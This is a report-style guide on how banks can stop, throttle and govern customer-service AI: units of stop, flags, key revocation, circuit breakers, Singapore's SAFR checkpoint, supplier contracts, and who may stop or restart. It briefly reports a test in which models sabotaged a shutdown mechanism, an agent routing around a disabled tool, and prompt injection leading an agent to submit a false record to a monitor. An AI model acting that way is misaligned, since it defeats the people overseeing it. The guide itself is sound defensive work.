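The smallest thing a bank can stop is one answer. In a rule-based system such as Erica, staff can disable a single stored reply. A generative assistant has no stored replies, so the bank has to remove the document behind the answer or add a filter that blocks the answer. Removing last year's fee table from the document store might fully fix the example bank's fault, or the AI might still find the old fee on a forgotten help page.

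Stopping a whole topic is safer when nobody is sure where the wrong answer comes from, but software that sorts messages will miss some questions on that topic. For example, a customer may ask what it costs to send money to a sister in Poland without using the word "fee" or "transfer". A topic stop reduces wrong answers quickly but rarely to zero, so staff should keep reading samples after they use it.

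An action is easier to stop cleanly, because the AI has to call a tool to carry it out, and the bank's software can refuse the call however the customer phrased the request. The AI can still explain how payments work when it can no longer make them. The bank also has to inform the AI that payments are blocked, or it may tell a customer that a payment has gone through.

A channel stop is suitable when the fault is in something only that channel uses, such as speech-to-text on the phone. If the fault is in the shared document store, closing the phone channel sends customers to the app, where they meet the same fault.

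Sometimes a fault affects only one customer group, such as business customers whose fees are in a separate table. A group stop keeps the system running for everyone else, but the bank must know which group a customer belongs to, and before login it often doesn't. It may also be unfair to withdraw a convenient service from, say, older customers and leave them with a long queue.

A bank should turn off the whole service when the fault could be anywhere, when the AI is showing customers each other's data, or when the logs have failed and nobody can see what it is doing. At the example bank, a full stop sends staff 720 more contacts an hour, and they have room for only 70. Stopping the AI only on transfers abroad sends them 36, if one in twenty of the contacts it resolves concerns that topic.

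### Slowing, restricting, approving and stopping

For any of these units, a bank can take a milder step than switching it off. Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that a mature programme has graduated controls: throttle the system, constrain it, put a human in the loop, and only then stop it fully. Meghji's reason was that taking an AI offline in the middle of payments or fraud checks, with no fallback, is itself an operational incident.

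Slowing the system down limits the harm from bad actions. Meghji warned that an agent could take a thousand bad actions in 20 seconds before anyone noticed. A limit of one action per second would reduce that to 20 actions in the same time. Slowing the system helps much less with wrong answers, because each customer who gets through still reads the wrong information, such as an incorrect fee.

Restricting keeps the use case running within narrower limits. The example bank could let its AI pay only people the customer has paid before, or lower the maximum amount it may send. This works well when staff know roughly which cases go wrong. If they are wrong, the harm continues within the new limits.

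Requiring approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that under the country's general framework for AI agents, which also applies outside finance, organisations should define checkpoints where a person must intervene, such as irreversible actions. Staff time limits how many actions people can approve. If a proper check of a payment takes three minutes, the example bank's seven spare people can approve 140 payments an hour if they do nothing else. Above that number, customers wait or the checks get worse.

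Meghji's advice was "never a single red button", which seems right for an agent that moves money. It is less convincing for a small bank whose chatbot only answers questions, because switching that chatbot off interrupts no transaction and every extra switch needs upkeep. Ten independent on-off switches also have 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible settings, more than a bank is likely to test.

A single switch is also better when time is short and nobody knows the cause. Meghji's own cautionary example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated a dormant program in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. At that rate, spending half an hour looking for the right small switch would have cost nearly $300 million. A customer-service AI won't lose money that fast, but the same reasoning applies. It makes sense for most banks to have a separate stop for each use case in the top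 group, plus one that stops everything, for staff to use when they can't tell which separate stop they need.

### How the controls work

It is unclear how many banks have such controls. Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols, while another 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The American Banker headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches overstates these results. Even the 34% may include respondents whose banks have kill switches.

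The simplest control is a configuration flag, a stored setting such as "card freezing: on" that the bank's software reads before it acts. When an employee changes the setting to "off", each running copy of the software follows the instructions engineers wrote for "off" from the next time it reads the setting. To save time, software often keeps its own copy of a setting and refreshes it at intervals. If it refreshes every 60 seconds, the AI can keep acting for up to a minute after the employee makes the change. Engineers must also decide what happens if the software can't read the setting. The default should be "off" for payments, though "on" may do less harm for freezing lost cards.

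Routing rules act before a message reaches the AI. Software checks the channel, the customer and the likely topic, then sends the message to the AI, a fixed page, an older scripted menu or a member of staff. The bank can stop the AI on one channel by changing where that channel's messages go. This works even if the AI is behaving unpredictably, because the AI never receives the message. Conversations already open may need a separate command, since some systems apply the rule only when a conversation begins.

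A third method is to revoke the AI's credentials, the digital keys that identify it to the bank's other systems. The payment system checks the key on each request, so once the bank revokes it, the system rejects every payment the AI attempts. The AI needs its own keys, ideally one for each tool. If it shares a key with the mobile app, revoking that key also stops customers from paying through the app.

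Keys that expire add further protection. A security design from Open Security Architecture includes them, along with limits on calls per session and on how long a task may run. If each key lasts 15 minutes, an AI that can't renew its key loses access within that time. The bank shouldn't rely on expiry alone in an emergency, because a payment system that doesn't check for revoked keys may accept the old one until it expires.

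Rate limits count the AI's calls to a tool and refuse any above a set number per minute, per customer or per day. A circuit breaker goes further by cutting the connection, without waiting for a person, when a count that should stay low, such as failed payments, passes a threshold. How often the breaker checks its count matters. Meghji's agent took a thousand actions in 20 seconds, so a breaker that checked once a minute could let 3,000 through, while one that checked at every call could be set to cut the agent off after 100.

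Circuit breakers act quickly but catch only a narrow range of problems. Like the alarms for breakdowns, they would miss a system quoting last year's transfer fee. A breaker can also trip on a harmless surge, such as when thousands of customers rightly freeze their cards after a shop chain reports stolen card data. For protective actions like card freezes, an alert to staff is probably better than an automatic cut-off.

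### Why the control must sit outside the AI

A bank can stop a topic by adding a line to the AI's instructions, such as "do not answer questions about transfer fees." This takes seconds and usually works, but it can fail because the model's answer also depends on the other text it receives, including an insistent customer's messages and any retrieved documents. A flag in the payment software doesn't have this weakness, because the software applies it without any input from the model.

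An AI can get round a stop without deliberately resisting it. If the bank switches off the tool for freezing cards, an agent that is trying to help may use the tool for reporting cards stolen, which cancels them permanently. The inventory should therefore group tools by what they achieve, so that one stop covers every tool in a group. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* cites a test in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The test was built to provoke this behaviour, so it doesn't show how often a bank's assistant would do it, but the result is reason enough to deny the AI any access to the flags, keys and rules that restrain it.

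The people who operate the switch may reach it through an AI tool that manages the bank's software. If that tool depends on the same model as the customer-service system, they may lose access to the switch when they need it.

### SAFR, a checkpoint before each action

Singapore's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposal MAS published in July 2026, is the most detailed public design for this kind of outside control in finance. MAS wrote it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Under SAFR, software checks every action an agent proposes before it takes effect, instead of waiting for a fault to stop the agent.

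Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components for checking an AI agent's proposed actions. The first, a "governance envelope", is a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. After an identity check matches the agent against a register, the controls repository, the bank's rulebook, supplies the rules for that action, drawn from law, the bank's own policies and the customer's instructions. A disposition engine compares the action with the rules, then allows it, allows it but flags it for monitoring, sends it to a person, or refuses it. An audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

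*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) reports that how strictly an action is checked depends on five factors: reversibility, the money at stake, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. The system would normally freeze a card at once, but a request to send most of a customer's savings to a new recipient in the middle of the night should go to a person.

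SAFR would also give a bank a convenient way to apply graduated measures, although its main purpose is routine authorisation. The example bank could change its rulebook to require a person's approval for every payment, or to refuse every payment, which would stop payments without stopping any other action.

According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce the record before each action, or by having a gateway intercept the calls the agent sends to other systems. The gateway fits better with the principle that a control shouldn't need the AI's cooperation. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that an attacker who plants instructions in text the agent reads could make it submit a false but consistent record. He recommends comparing the record with an independent log of the agent's calls. His employer, Treblle, sells software that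 keeps such logs, but the advice is sound whether or not a bank buys it.

SAFR checks whether the agent has permission to act, not whether the action is right. Say a customer with two cards loses one, and the AI freezes the other. SAFR would allow this because the agent is on the register, the rules permit the action, and the customer can reverse it. If SAFR covered only actions, it wouldn't check the wrong transfer fee, because the AI gave that fee in an answer. A bank that adopted SAFR would still need topic stops and people reading conversations.

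Banks do not have to adopt SAFR, which is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). In August, MAS did not commit to making it mandatory in response to a parliamentary question about doing so, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS has since released an open-source version for firms to experiment with (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). The next phase addresses customers' own agents and includes a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank identify whom an agent represents and what it may do, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

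### Reaching the safe state

Any stop, whatever the mechanism, interrupts some customers mid-conversation. The average number of open conversations equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average length. At the example bank, if each contact spends five minutes with the AI, a full stop would interrupt an average of 1,200 × 5/60 = 100 conversations.

The software should first refuse new work and then deal with those hundred. If a customer has only asked a question, it can keep the login and the transcript and pass both to staff, or show a message listing other ways to get help. Leaving the chat window open with no reply is the worst choice, because the customer can't tell a stop from a slow connection.

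Banks need to sort transactions by how far they have gone. If the customer hasn't confirmed a payment, the software cancels the draft and tells the customer. If the payment system has reported success, the payment stands, and staff can review it later. If the AI has sent a payment but hasn't received a reply, the payment may or may not have gone through, and sending it again could pay the recipient twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference before sending it. Staff or software can then look up the reference, and the payment system can recognise and reject a repeat.

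Some tasks have several steps. To replace a card, for example, the AI cancels the old one and then orders the new one, and a stop between the two leaves the customer with no card and none on the way. If the AI's actions are the problem, the bank should stop it at once and have an employee complete the task. If the fault lies elsewhere, the bank can let such tasks finish within a time limit of a minute or two.

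JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, which the bank sent to the FSB in July 2026, recommends that agents themselves be able to pause, return to a known safe state, hand over to a person or end a task without losing data. It also warns about agents that repeatedly retry a failing step and compound the error. These abilities are useful, but the systems an agent calls should enforce the same limits in case the agent lacks them.

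Stopping the AI also leaves in place whatever it set up earlier. If an agent created a weekly transfer into savings, the bank's ordinary payment system will keep making the transfer after the agent is off. If the fault is in how the agent created such instructions, staff need a list of them, which they can get only from the logs.

The table applies all this to five use cases at the example bank, including a payment tool that it might add.

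| Use case and score | Unit of stop | Mechanism | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking fraud reports by phone (27) | Channel | Routing rule at the bank's own phone exchange | New calls go straight to staff; open calls transfer with what the customer has said so far |
| Paying other people (18) | Action | Circuit breaker, then withdrawal of the payment key | Each payment has gone out once or not at all; unconfirmed drafts cancelled |
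| Talking to customers behind on a loan (18) | Customer group | Routing rule based on account status | Staff take over open conversations; no repayment plan half agreed |
| Explaining fees (12) | Topic | Routing rule to a fixed page, plus removal of the faulty document | Customers see the current fee table and can ask for staff |
| Freezing a lost card (4) | Action | Configuration flag covering every tool that blocks cards | Each request has frozen the right card or gone to staff; the app's own freeze button still works |

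The score for customers who are behind on a loan is 3 × 3 × 2. The consequences are serious because these customers are often in distress and have fewer protections than loan applicants. Duffus and May report that bankers in Wolters Kluwer's survey ranked debt collection as the function where AI poses the greatest risk of harm to customers, about ten points ahead of lending.

### When a supplier runs the system

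If a supplier hosts the phone assistant in the table, the bank can still stop it completely without the supplier's help, provided that the bank kept control of its phone number and access keys when it signed the contract. The bank can route calls to that number elsewhere and revoke the keys it issues, which the assistant needs to read customer records.

The supplier controls what happens between those ends. Only its software can switch off one topic, close open calls properly or hand over the transcripts. Some suppliers now sell such controls. Fiserv, which provides core software to US banks, launched a platform for AI agents in May 2026 with kill switches, human approval and audit trails, though PYMNTS reported in August that only two institutions were running it, as a trial. The bank should find out whether its own staff can operate such a switch outside office hours or must first open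 a support ticket.

The contract has to settle this, because a named person inside the bank has no real authority over a supplier's system if the contract never granted it, as Duffus and May argue. They say that older software agreements typically lack the necessary terms. They recommend four:

- a prompt report whenever something goes wrong
- enough information to see how the model works and what data it uses
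- an obligation to pass on customers' complaints that may stem from the AI
- a right to know when the supplier changes the model

Their employer gains if banks worry about this, but the terms follow directly from what someone needs to know before stopping a system.

These terms would be more useful with more detail. The bank should be able to stop the system without the supplier's consent or a penalty for lost volume, and the terms should set a maximum time for the stop to take effect. They should also define "prompt" as a number of hours. The supplier should give notice of a model change early enough for the bank to test the new version, and the bank should be able to stay on the old one until it has finished testing. The supplier should also report faults at its other customers, since the same model may make the same mistakes at this bank. A small bank won't get all of this. If it has to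 choose, it should put the right to stop first, because it may still discover a fault without notice from the supplier but can't act on it unless it can stop the system.

The supplier often rents its model from a large AI company, a fourth party with which the bank has no contract. The AI company can change or withdraw the model on its own schedule. The bank can require its supplier to keep a second model ready and to pass on every notice it receives, but the AI company may not send notice of every change.

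JPMorganChase told the FSB that controls over AI agents may depend on information from technology providers. It asked for policy expectations that would make those providers maintain minimum controls and share more information with their customers. The request is self-interested, since it would move some of the work from banks to the providers. But if one of the world's largest banks wants regulators' help getting this information, smaller banks are unlikely to get it by negotiating.

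So the bank needs its own way to notice changes. Every morning, it can ask the assistant a fixed set of questions to which the bank already knows the answers, and compare the replies with the previous day's. Fifty questions, including one about the fee for a transfer abroad, would take a few minutes to run. They won't reveal every change in the model, but they could catch a wrong fee before the first customer asks about it.

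## Deciding who may stop the system

If the AI gives last year's fee for a transfer abroad in the morning test, an employee can change a routing rule in seconds so that the AI no longer handles that topic. Finding someone with the authority to make that change can take much longer, depending on who at the bank has it.

### Four possible holders

A bank can let any employee stop the system, or it can limit that authority to the supervisor on shift (the team leader at the example bank), a duty officer, or a named executive or committee. A duty officer is a manager who answers urgent calls for a set period, usually from home at night.

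At the rate assumed earlier, the example bank's AI gives three customers the wrong transfer fee every five minutes. The delays in the table are assumptions, and a bank should replace them with its own measured times.

| Holder | Delay | Wrong fees meanwhile | Information | Likely mistake | Cover at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | 1 minute | 0 or 1 | One conversation, in detail | Stopping a topic over one odd case | Only while staff are at work |
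| Shift supervisor | 5 minutes | 3 | Reports from a whole team | Leaving the AI on to keep the queue short | Only if there is a night shift |
| Duty officer | 20 minutes | 12 | All channels, but second-hand | Misjudging a fault from a description | Good, with a deputy |
| Named executive | 30 minutes | 18 | Legal and business costs, little detail | Asking for more evidence first | Poor |
| Committee | 2 hours | 72 | Several specialists' views | Waiting for one more person to join | Very poor |

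The people who can act fastest know the least about the rest of the bank. An employee who has just corrected the fee for an angry customer has strong evidence that one answer was wrong, but can't tell whether the AI gave it to anyone else. An executive can weigh the longer queues from stopping the system against the legal risk of leaving it on, but by then the AI has given 18 customers the wrong fee. Toyota and the US regulator of offshore drilling both deal with this problem by dividing the power to stop work among several people.

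### Toyota's cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which lights a signboard, called the andon, to show where the trouble is. Toyota says the worker can stop the line this way. The company's 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), is more exact. Pulling the cord calls a supervisor at once, but the line keeps running to the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, and stops there only if the supervisor and the worker have not yet cleared the fault. A reader asked which description was right, and the company replied in the comments under Toyota UK's *Andon* that essentially both were.

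The supervisor, whom Toyota now calls a team leader, has between 5 and 30 seconds to respond before the line stops, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. If the line does stop, only one segment halts, and small buffers between segments keep the others running for about ten minutes at most. Toyota waits for the fixed position before stopping the line partly because a worker interrupted halfway through a job may make a new mistake, which is also why a bank needs a safe state.

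Nobody has to approve the stop, so the line halts even if the team leader is slow to arrive. In a 1998 teaching case, Flinchbaugh describes a different arrangement, in which the worker signals and the team leader decides whether to stop. The two hardly differ in a factory where the leader arrives within seconds. But if a bank's AI system is giving customers the wrong fee while the team leader is in a meeting, staff can switch the topic off under the first arrangement, whereas under the second customers keep reading the wrong fee. The first is better to copy wherever a needless stop does little harm.

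Workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pull the andon cord 5,000 times a day for 2,000 vehicles, or two to three times per vehicle, according to Gemba Academy, a training company that cites Toyota's virtual tour of the plant. The figure is second-hand and may be old. It fits an instruction that Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports, to pull the cord even on a suspicion.

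A call to stop the system only works if somebody responds to it. Toyota team leaders are expected to be available for andon calls and, between calls, to look into the causes of earlier ones, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026). Liker and Meier advise against installing cords before such leaders are in place. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, has seen a hospital route its "stop the line" calls to an e-mail inbox and to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. A bank would have the same problem if its staff reported AI faults in a chat channel that nobody watched.

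A team leader on a car assembly line can check a reported fault before the line stops because the faulty car is still there, but a bank customer who has read a wrong fee leaves with the wrong information. At the example bank, allowing a supervisor three minutes to check a problem before the system stops would result in about two more wrong fees, which is tolerable. For payments to strangers, the system should stop immediately.

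### Stop-work authority offshore

Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have required operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work immediately, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage. Anyone told to stop must comply at once, and the person in charge of the job is responsible for making sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way. The rules are published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

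The power to restart work is separate and belongs only to the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility. That person decides when the danger is over, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone aboard must always know who that person is, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. If several facilities are working together, one person holds ultimate authority over all of them.

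Two of these details would work well in a bank. Under a rule like the offshore one, if the head of customer service told an engineer to operate the kill switch, the engineer would do so before asking questions. And where a supplier runs the phone assistant, one person should have authority over the whole service, so that the bank and the supplier don't each wait for the other to act.

The offshore threshold for stopping work is less suited to banks, because mistakes such as charging the wrong transfer fee don't endanger lives. If a bank copied the offshore wording, the authority to stop the system would almost never apply.

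### How often people use the power

Letting everyone stop work doesn't mean that they will. In 2010 the RAD Group, a safety-training consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. According to EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), 97% said their company let them stop unsafe work, yet they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. *Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) adds that two-thirds of the respondents worked in oil and gas services and that the rate rose to 62% for acts they also wrote up on an observation card. Respondents were recalling their own conduct, so they probably overstated how often they stepped in. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* later reported the result as more than 60% of workers who would not speak up, but the 39% is a share of unsafe acts and conditions, not of workers.

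A quarter of respondents said they stayed silent because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry, which was the most common reason. A fifth said that speaking up would make no difference. The team that built a bank's chatbot may likewise take it personally when an employee stops the system. An employee whose last three reports about the AI went unanswered will also have learned that reporting makes no difference.

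Fear of blame can be severe, though it was less prominent in that survey than one might expect. Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, a review of its safety culture found that only 46.3% of participants felt they could report their own risky mistakes without fear of reprisal (National Academies, *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment*, 2018). The question was about admitting errors rather than stopping work, but a worker who expects to be punished for admitting an error is unlikely to feel safe stopping work.

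Production targets also discourage employees from stopping the system, though less openly. A RAD Group consultant argued in ISHN's *Hardwired inhibitions* that a stop-work policy removes the fear of formal punishment but leaves deadlines and other pressures in place. HSE Review reported that half of the crews on offshore support vessels would compromise safety rather than say no to a client or senior manager, although that study had feedback from only 50 people. An employee at the example bank handles ten contacts an hour, so spending five minutes reporting a fault means handling almost one fewer contact. If the bank ranks staff by contacts handled, reporting a fault counts against them.

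Employees who are unsure whether something is wrong also tend to assume that someone else will act. Michael Allen of the RAD Group told Safety+Health that when several people notice something unsafe, they often all expect another person to deal with it. Spreading customers across many employees makes this worse. If one in twenty of the example bank's 480 hourly handoffs concerns a transfer abroad, 24 such customers reach 55 employees in an hour. If they were spread randomly, about 35 employees would see none and only about four would see more than one. Most employees who meet the fault therefore meet it once, and it looks like a customer's misunderstanding. Somebody has to collect these single sightings, and a team leader can do that only if employees can call her about even a slight doubt.

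*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes repair crews at a water utility who stopped work without any of this difficulty. A researcher rode with six crews over three months, and crews stopped jobs on more than half of the days he observed. Crews working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better equipment or more people. They did not have to justify this and didn't think of it as a safety decision. Formal checklists led to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor. Crews thought that most of the checklist items they couldn't meet would be just as impossible for the next crew.

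Six crews at one utility are a small sample, and many of the handovers had little to do with danger. Still, the explanation that people stop readily when they can see another way to get the job done is persuasive. When a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free, the crews carried on. A team leader who switches off the transfer topic knows that her colleagues can take the 36 extra contacts an hour, but she also knows that they couldn't cope if she switched off everything. A written policy won't make that second decision feel routine.

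### A named person or a committee

Duffus and May argue that accountability spread across a committee tends to stall when speed matters most, because no individual can act. They give no cases, but a simple calculation supports their claim. Suppose each manager has an 80% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes, independently of the others. The bank would reach a duty officer or a deputy in that time 96% of the time, but all three members of a committee that has to agree only 51% of the time, and the committee would still have to discuss the matter.

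One advantage of a committee is that it is harder to punish than an individual. The United Steelworkers' *Stop Work Authority* (2022), a union guide, advises workers to stop work as a group where they can, because employers are then much less likely to retaliate. Acting as a group may protect managers too. A duty officer who alone takes the AI offline on the last day of the quarter, and turns out to be wrong, is very exposed to blame.

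The bank can get most of that protection without the delay if the committee agrees in advance who may stop what, signs the delegation, and reviews each stop afterwards. The person who acts then already has the committee's approval. The bank needs to name someone for each hour of the week, because a single office-holder, such as the head of operations, will sometimes be unreachable.

### The cost of needless stops

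If many people can stop the system, they may stop it too often. How much that matters depends on how much harm a needless stop does.

Let *p* be the chance that a suspected fault is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the stop causes customers whether or not the fault is real. On average, stopping is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If a wrong fee harms a customer ten times as much as being passed to a member of staff, an employee should stop the system from handling the topic once the chance of a real fault exceeds one in ten. At that threshold, nine out of ten stops would be mistakes, but the justified one would prevent as much harm as all ten caused.

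English hospitals offer a rough test of letting many people raise an alarm. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff who fear that a patient is getting worse can call for an urgent review by another team. NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reported 12,301 calls, of which 4,047 helped to identify acute deterioration and 524 led to potentially life-saving transfers. The scheme seems worthwhile even though about two calls in three did not help to identify acute deterioration. The calls did not overwhelm hospitals either. There were fewer than 700 a month, compared with about 1.5 million admissions a month nationally according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), though the scheme did not yet cover every hospital. However, a call under Martha's Rule only summons help and does not stop anything, so a needless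 call is less disruptive than needlessly stopping a system.

At the example bank, a needless stop on transfers abroad does very little harm, because staff can absorb the extra contacts. A needless full stop would do more harm, because in 15 minutes 300 customers would arrive and staff could serve about 137. If the other 163 all waited, the bank would need more than two hours after the restart to clear the queue with its spare capacity of 70 contacts an hour.

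Eric Bertolet, a safety manager at an industrial contractor, objected in Safety+Health that stop-work authority can shift responsibility onto employees, when the employer shouldn't be giving them unsafe work in the first place. Havinga and colleagues likewise note that such policies can create a duty to stop, which a company can use against a worker after an accident. A bank that gives 55 people the power to stop its AI may be tempted to blame them for not using it when something goes wrong. The delegation should therefore say that staff may stop the AI if they suspect a fault, and leave the duty to detect faults with the bank's managers.

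### Many small stops, few full stops, fewer restarts

The usual compromise is to let many people stop part of the system, a few stop all of it, and fewer still restart it. This works well for the transfer fee fault, but other faults expose three weaknesses.

A team leader needs the power to order a full stop herself for a short list of faults, such as the app showing customers other people's balances. Suppose two customers report this fault to her, but only the duty officer may order a full stop and takes 20 minutes to respond. The AI serves another 400 customers in that time. For other faults, the bank can borrow Toyota's default. The team leader would request a full stop, which would take effect after five minutes unless the duty officer cancelled it. If the duty officer didn't respond, the AI would serve only 100 more customers at the same rate before stopping.

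The second weakness is that a "small" stop can do serious harm. Switching off the AI that takes fraud reports by phone is only a partial stop, and during the day the calls go to staff. At night there may be no staff, and a customer whose savings are disappearing would hear a recorded message. The bank should grade stops by what customers lose, which can change with the time of day, rather than by how much of the system is switched off. Small stops also add up. Stopping two topics the size of transfers abroad would send staff 72 contacts an hour, slightly more than they can handle, so one person needs to see every stop in force.

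Limiting who can restart the system is the soundest part of the compromise, because the people watching the queue are under the most pressure to resume. The offshore rules let only one person authorize a restart, whatever kind of stop it was. In a bank, that would probably discourage stops. If a team leader knows that a topic she switches off on Friday afternoon will stay off until a director returns on Monday, she will want to be very sure before she does it. At Toyota, the team leader who answers the call can cancel it by pulling the cord again. A similar rule would suit topics, which the duty officer could restore the same day. Restarting payments or the whole service would require a more senior decision.

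### What makes the authority real

Someone who holds the power to stop the system must delegate it in writing. In Britain that person will often be the executive who is responsible under the senior managers regime. The delegation should name the role and its deputies, list the stops it covers, and state that the holder needs no permission. One sentence can cover most of this: "The team leader on shift may switch off any topic on suspicion, without asking anyone, and will not have to show afterwards that the fault was real."

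If the duty officer doesn't answer within five minutes, the phone system should automatically ring the next deputy, who then takes over. A shift shouldn't end until the next officer has accepted the role. The screen that staff use to report faults should show the names of the current duty officer and deputies.

When staff have written authority to stop the system but can't do so, the reason is most often that they lack system access, though no survey seems to have measured this. The team leader needs her own login to the stop control on the computer she normally uses, and it must work when the AI platform is down. If only an engineer can operate the control, the bank needs an engineer on call during the same hours as the duty officer.

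Overseers of any chatbot need the competence and training that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Training people to be assertive is less promising. Havinga and colleagues point out that aviation's courses in speaking up made trainees more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but that researchers have not found that the wider training programmes improve safety. Training time seems better spent on practising how to stop the system until it is as routine as a handoff.

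Holders also need time. If the example bank's team leaders are among its 55 customer-service staff, each one it frees from answering customers reduces capacity by 10 contacts an hour. It could free three and still have room for 40 extra contacts, enough to absorb a stop on transfers abroad. A finance department will notice this apparently idle capacity. Liker told Lean Blog about a Ford plant in Dearborn that created team leaders to respond to cord pulls. Ford's finance staff warned that the role might be cut if the plant couldn't show its value in comparison with a sister plant without it. The plant returned to its old habits. Liker thought the plan would have worked with more time, but could not prove it.

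Whether staff are protected from reprisal depends on what happens after a mistaken stop. Graban says the test is how the supervisor responds to the second false alarm and the fifth, when the supervisor is less patient. A bank can help by keeping stops out of performance reviews and by telling the person who stopped the AI what the investigation found. It can also let staff appeal to the risk department if a manager overrules them. After Deepwater Horizon, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended a stronger protection for drilling, a way to take an unresolved stop to the regulator.

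Finally, nobody with the authority to stop or restart the AI should have a bonus tied to its uptime or to the share of contacts it resolves. At the example bank, that share is normally 60%. A full stop of one hour would cut the day's figure to 54%, so a manager with a bonus target of 58% would lose money by stopping the system when it needed to be stopped.

### An authority table for the example bank

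The example bank has three levels above its ordinary employees: the team leader on shift, the duty officer, and the operations director, each with a deputy. The table covers the use cases from the earlier inventory, including the payment tool the bank might add.

| What stops | While staff are at work | At night | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic, such as fees | Any employee asks; the topic goes off after three minutes unless the team leader clears the report | Duty officer | Duty officer, the same day |
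| Paying other people | Any employee, at once | Duty officer; the circuit breaker also acts by itself | Operations director |
| Freezing a lost card | Team leader, after checking that the app's own freeze button works | Duty officer, after the same check | Duty officer |
| Talking to customers behind on a loan | Team leader, at once | Duty officer | Operations director |
| Taking fraud reports by phone | Team leader, at once | Duty officer, after opening a staffed emergency line | Duty officer |
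| The whole service | Duty officer, at once; team leader after five minutes without a reply, or at once if customers can see each other's data | Duty officer | Operations director |

Any employee may stop the AI from making payments, even though this is the most dangerous thing it does, because customers can still pay through the app's ordinary screens. Freezing cards scored lowest in the inventory, but stopping the AI from doing it requires a team leader, because a needless stop could leave a customer unable to block a stolen card. The duty officer hears of every stop immediately. If stops use up the spare capacity of 70 contacts an hour, the duty officer finds more staff but does not cancel a stop to shorten the queue.

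Delegating authority cannot fill the gap in the night column. The duty officer is asleep and no employee is reading conversations or taking handoffs, so if a wrong answer sets off no alarm, the AI will keep giving it until morning. The example bank could pay for a night shift, or it could switch off payments and loan conversations every evening and let the AI answer only questions where the bank can correct a mistake the next day.

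## Setting the conditions for a stop

The example bank's team leader may switch off a topic on suspicion, but the bank has not yet defined when she must. Without written triggers, she has to decide each time how much evidence is enough, usually while customers are waiting. Many banks seem to be in this position. Meghji told American Banker that most institutions using AI have no "trip wires defining what abnormal behavior even looks like", so nobody would stop the system until the damage was done.

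### One event or a rate

On a normal day, 24 of the bank's 12,000 conversations (0.2%) contain a serious error. If each one required a stop, the AI would hardly ever be on. A fault that causes wrong fees, failed handoffs or complaints makes them more frequent than usual, so the trigger for a stop has to be a rate.

A few kinds of event normally never happen, and a single occurrence is enough to justify a stop. If the app shows a customer someone else's balance, other customers are probably seeing the same kind of error, and the bank can't undo the disclosure. A single unauthorised payment is also enough, because the bank may never recover the money from the next one.

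A customer in danger, such as one who mentions suicide or is moving savings on a caller's instructions, needs to be handed to a person at once, before anyone considers a stop. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that NatWest's agent for fraud reports and disputed payments hands over when it detects signs of vulnerability. In the bank's own tests, the agent recognised more than 90% of the cases that called for a handoff, so it may have missed up to one in ten. If an AI keeps chatting with a customer in danger, its handoff rule has failed, and the next such customer depends on the same rule. A single failure of this kind should therefore require the bank to stop the AI for that use case. If the AI fails to hand over a customer who merely prefers a person, the bank can count that towards a failure rate instead of stopping at once.

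A rate trigger needs a count, a period and a normal level to compare with. Anyone can check "five complaints about fees in a day, when one is usual", but "too many complaints about fees" leaves the team leader to decide how many is too many. Percentage triggers also need a minimum count, because a single failure in a quiet hour with ten handoffs is a 10% failure rate.

A weak sign, such as one wrong fee that an employee has confirmed, should permit a stop if stopping does little harm. A strong sign, or a severe harm, should require a stop. Software should stop the system automatically only if it can recognise the event without interpreting language and a needless stop would do customers little harm. A payment with no matching confirmation from the customer meets both conditions, since customers have another way to pay. Stopping the whole system should almost never be automatic, because a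 needless stop leaves hundreds of customers in a queue.

### Signals and their blind spots

| Signal | Finds | Misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transcript review | Any kind of error, at its true rate | Most rare errors on any one day | Hours to a day |
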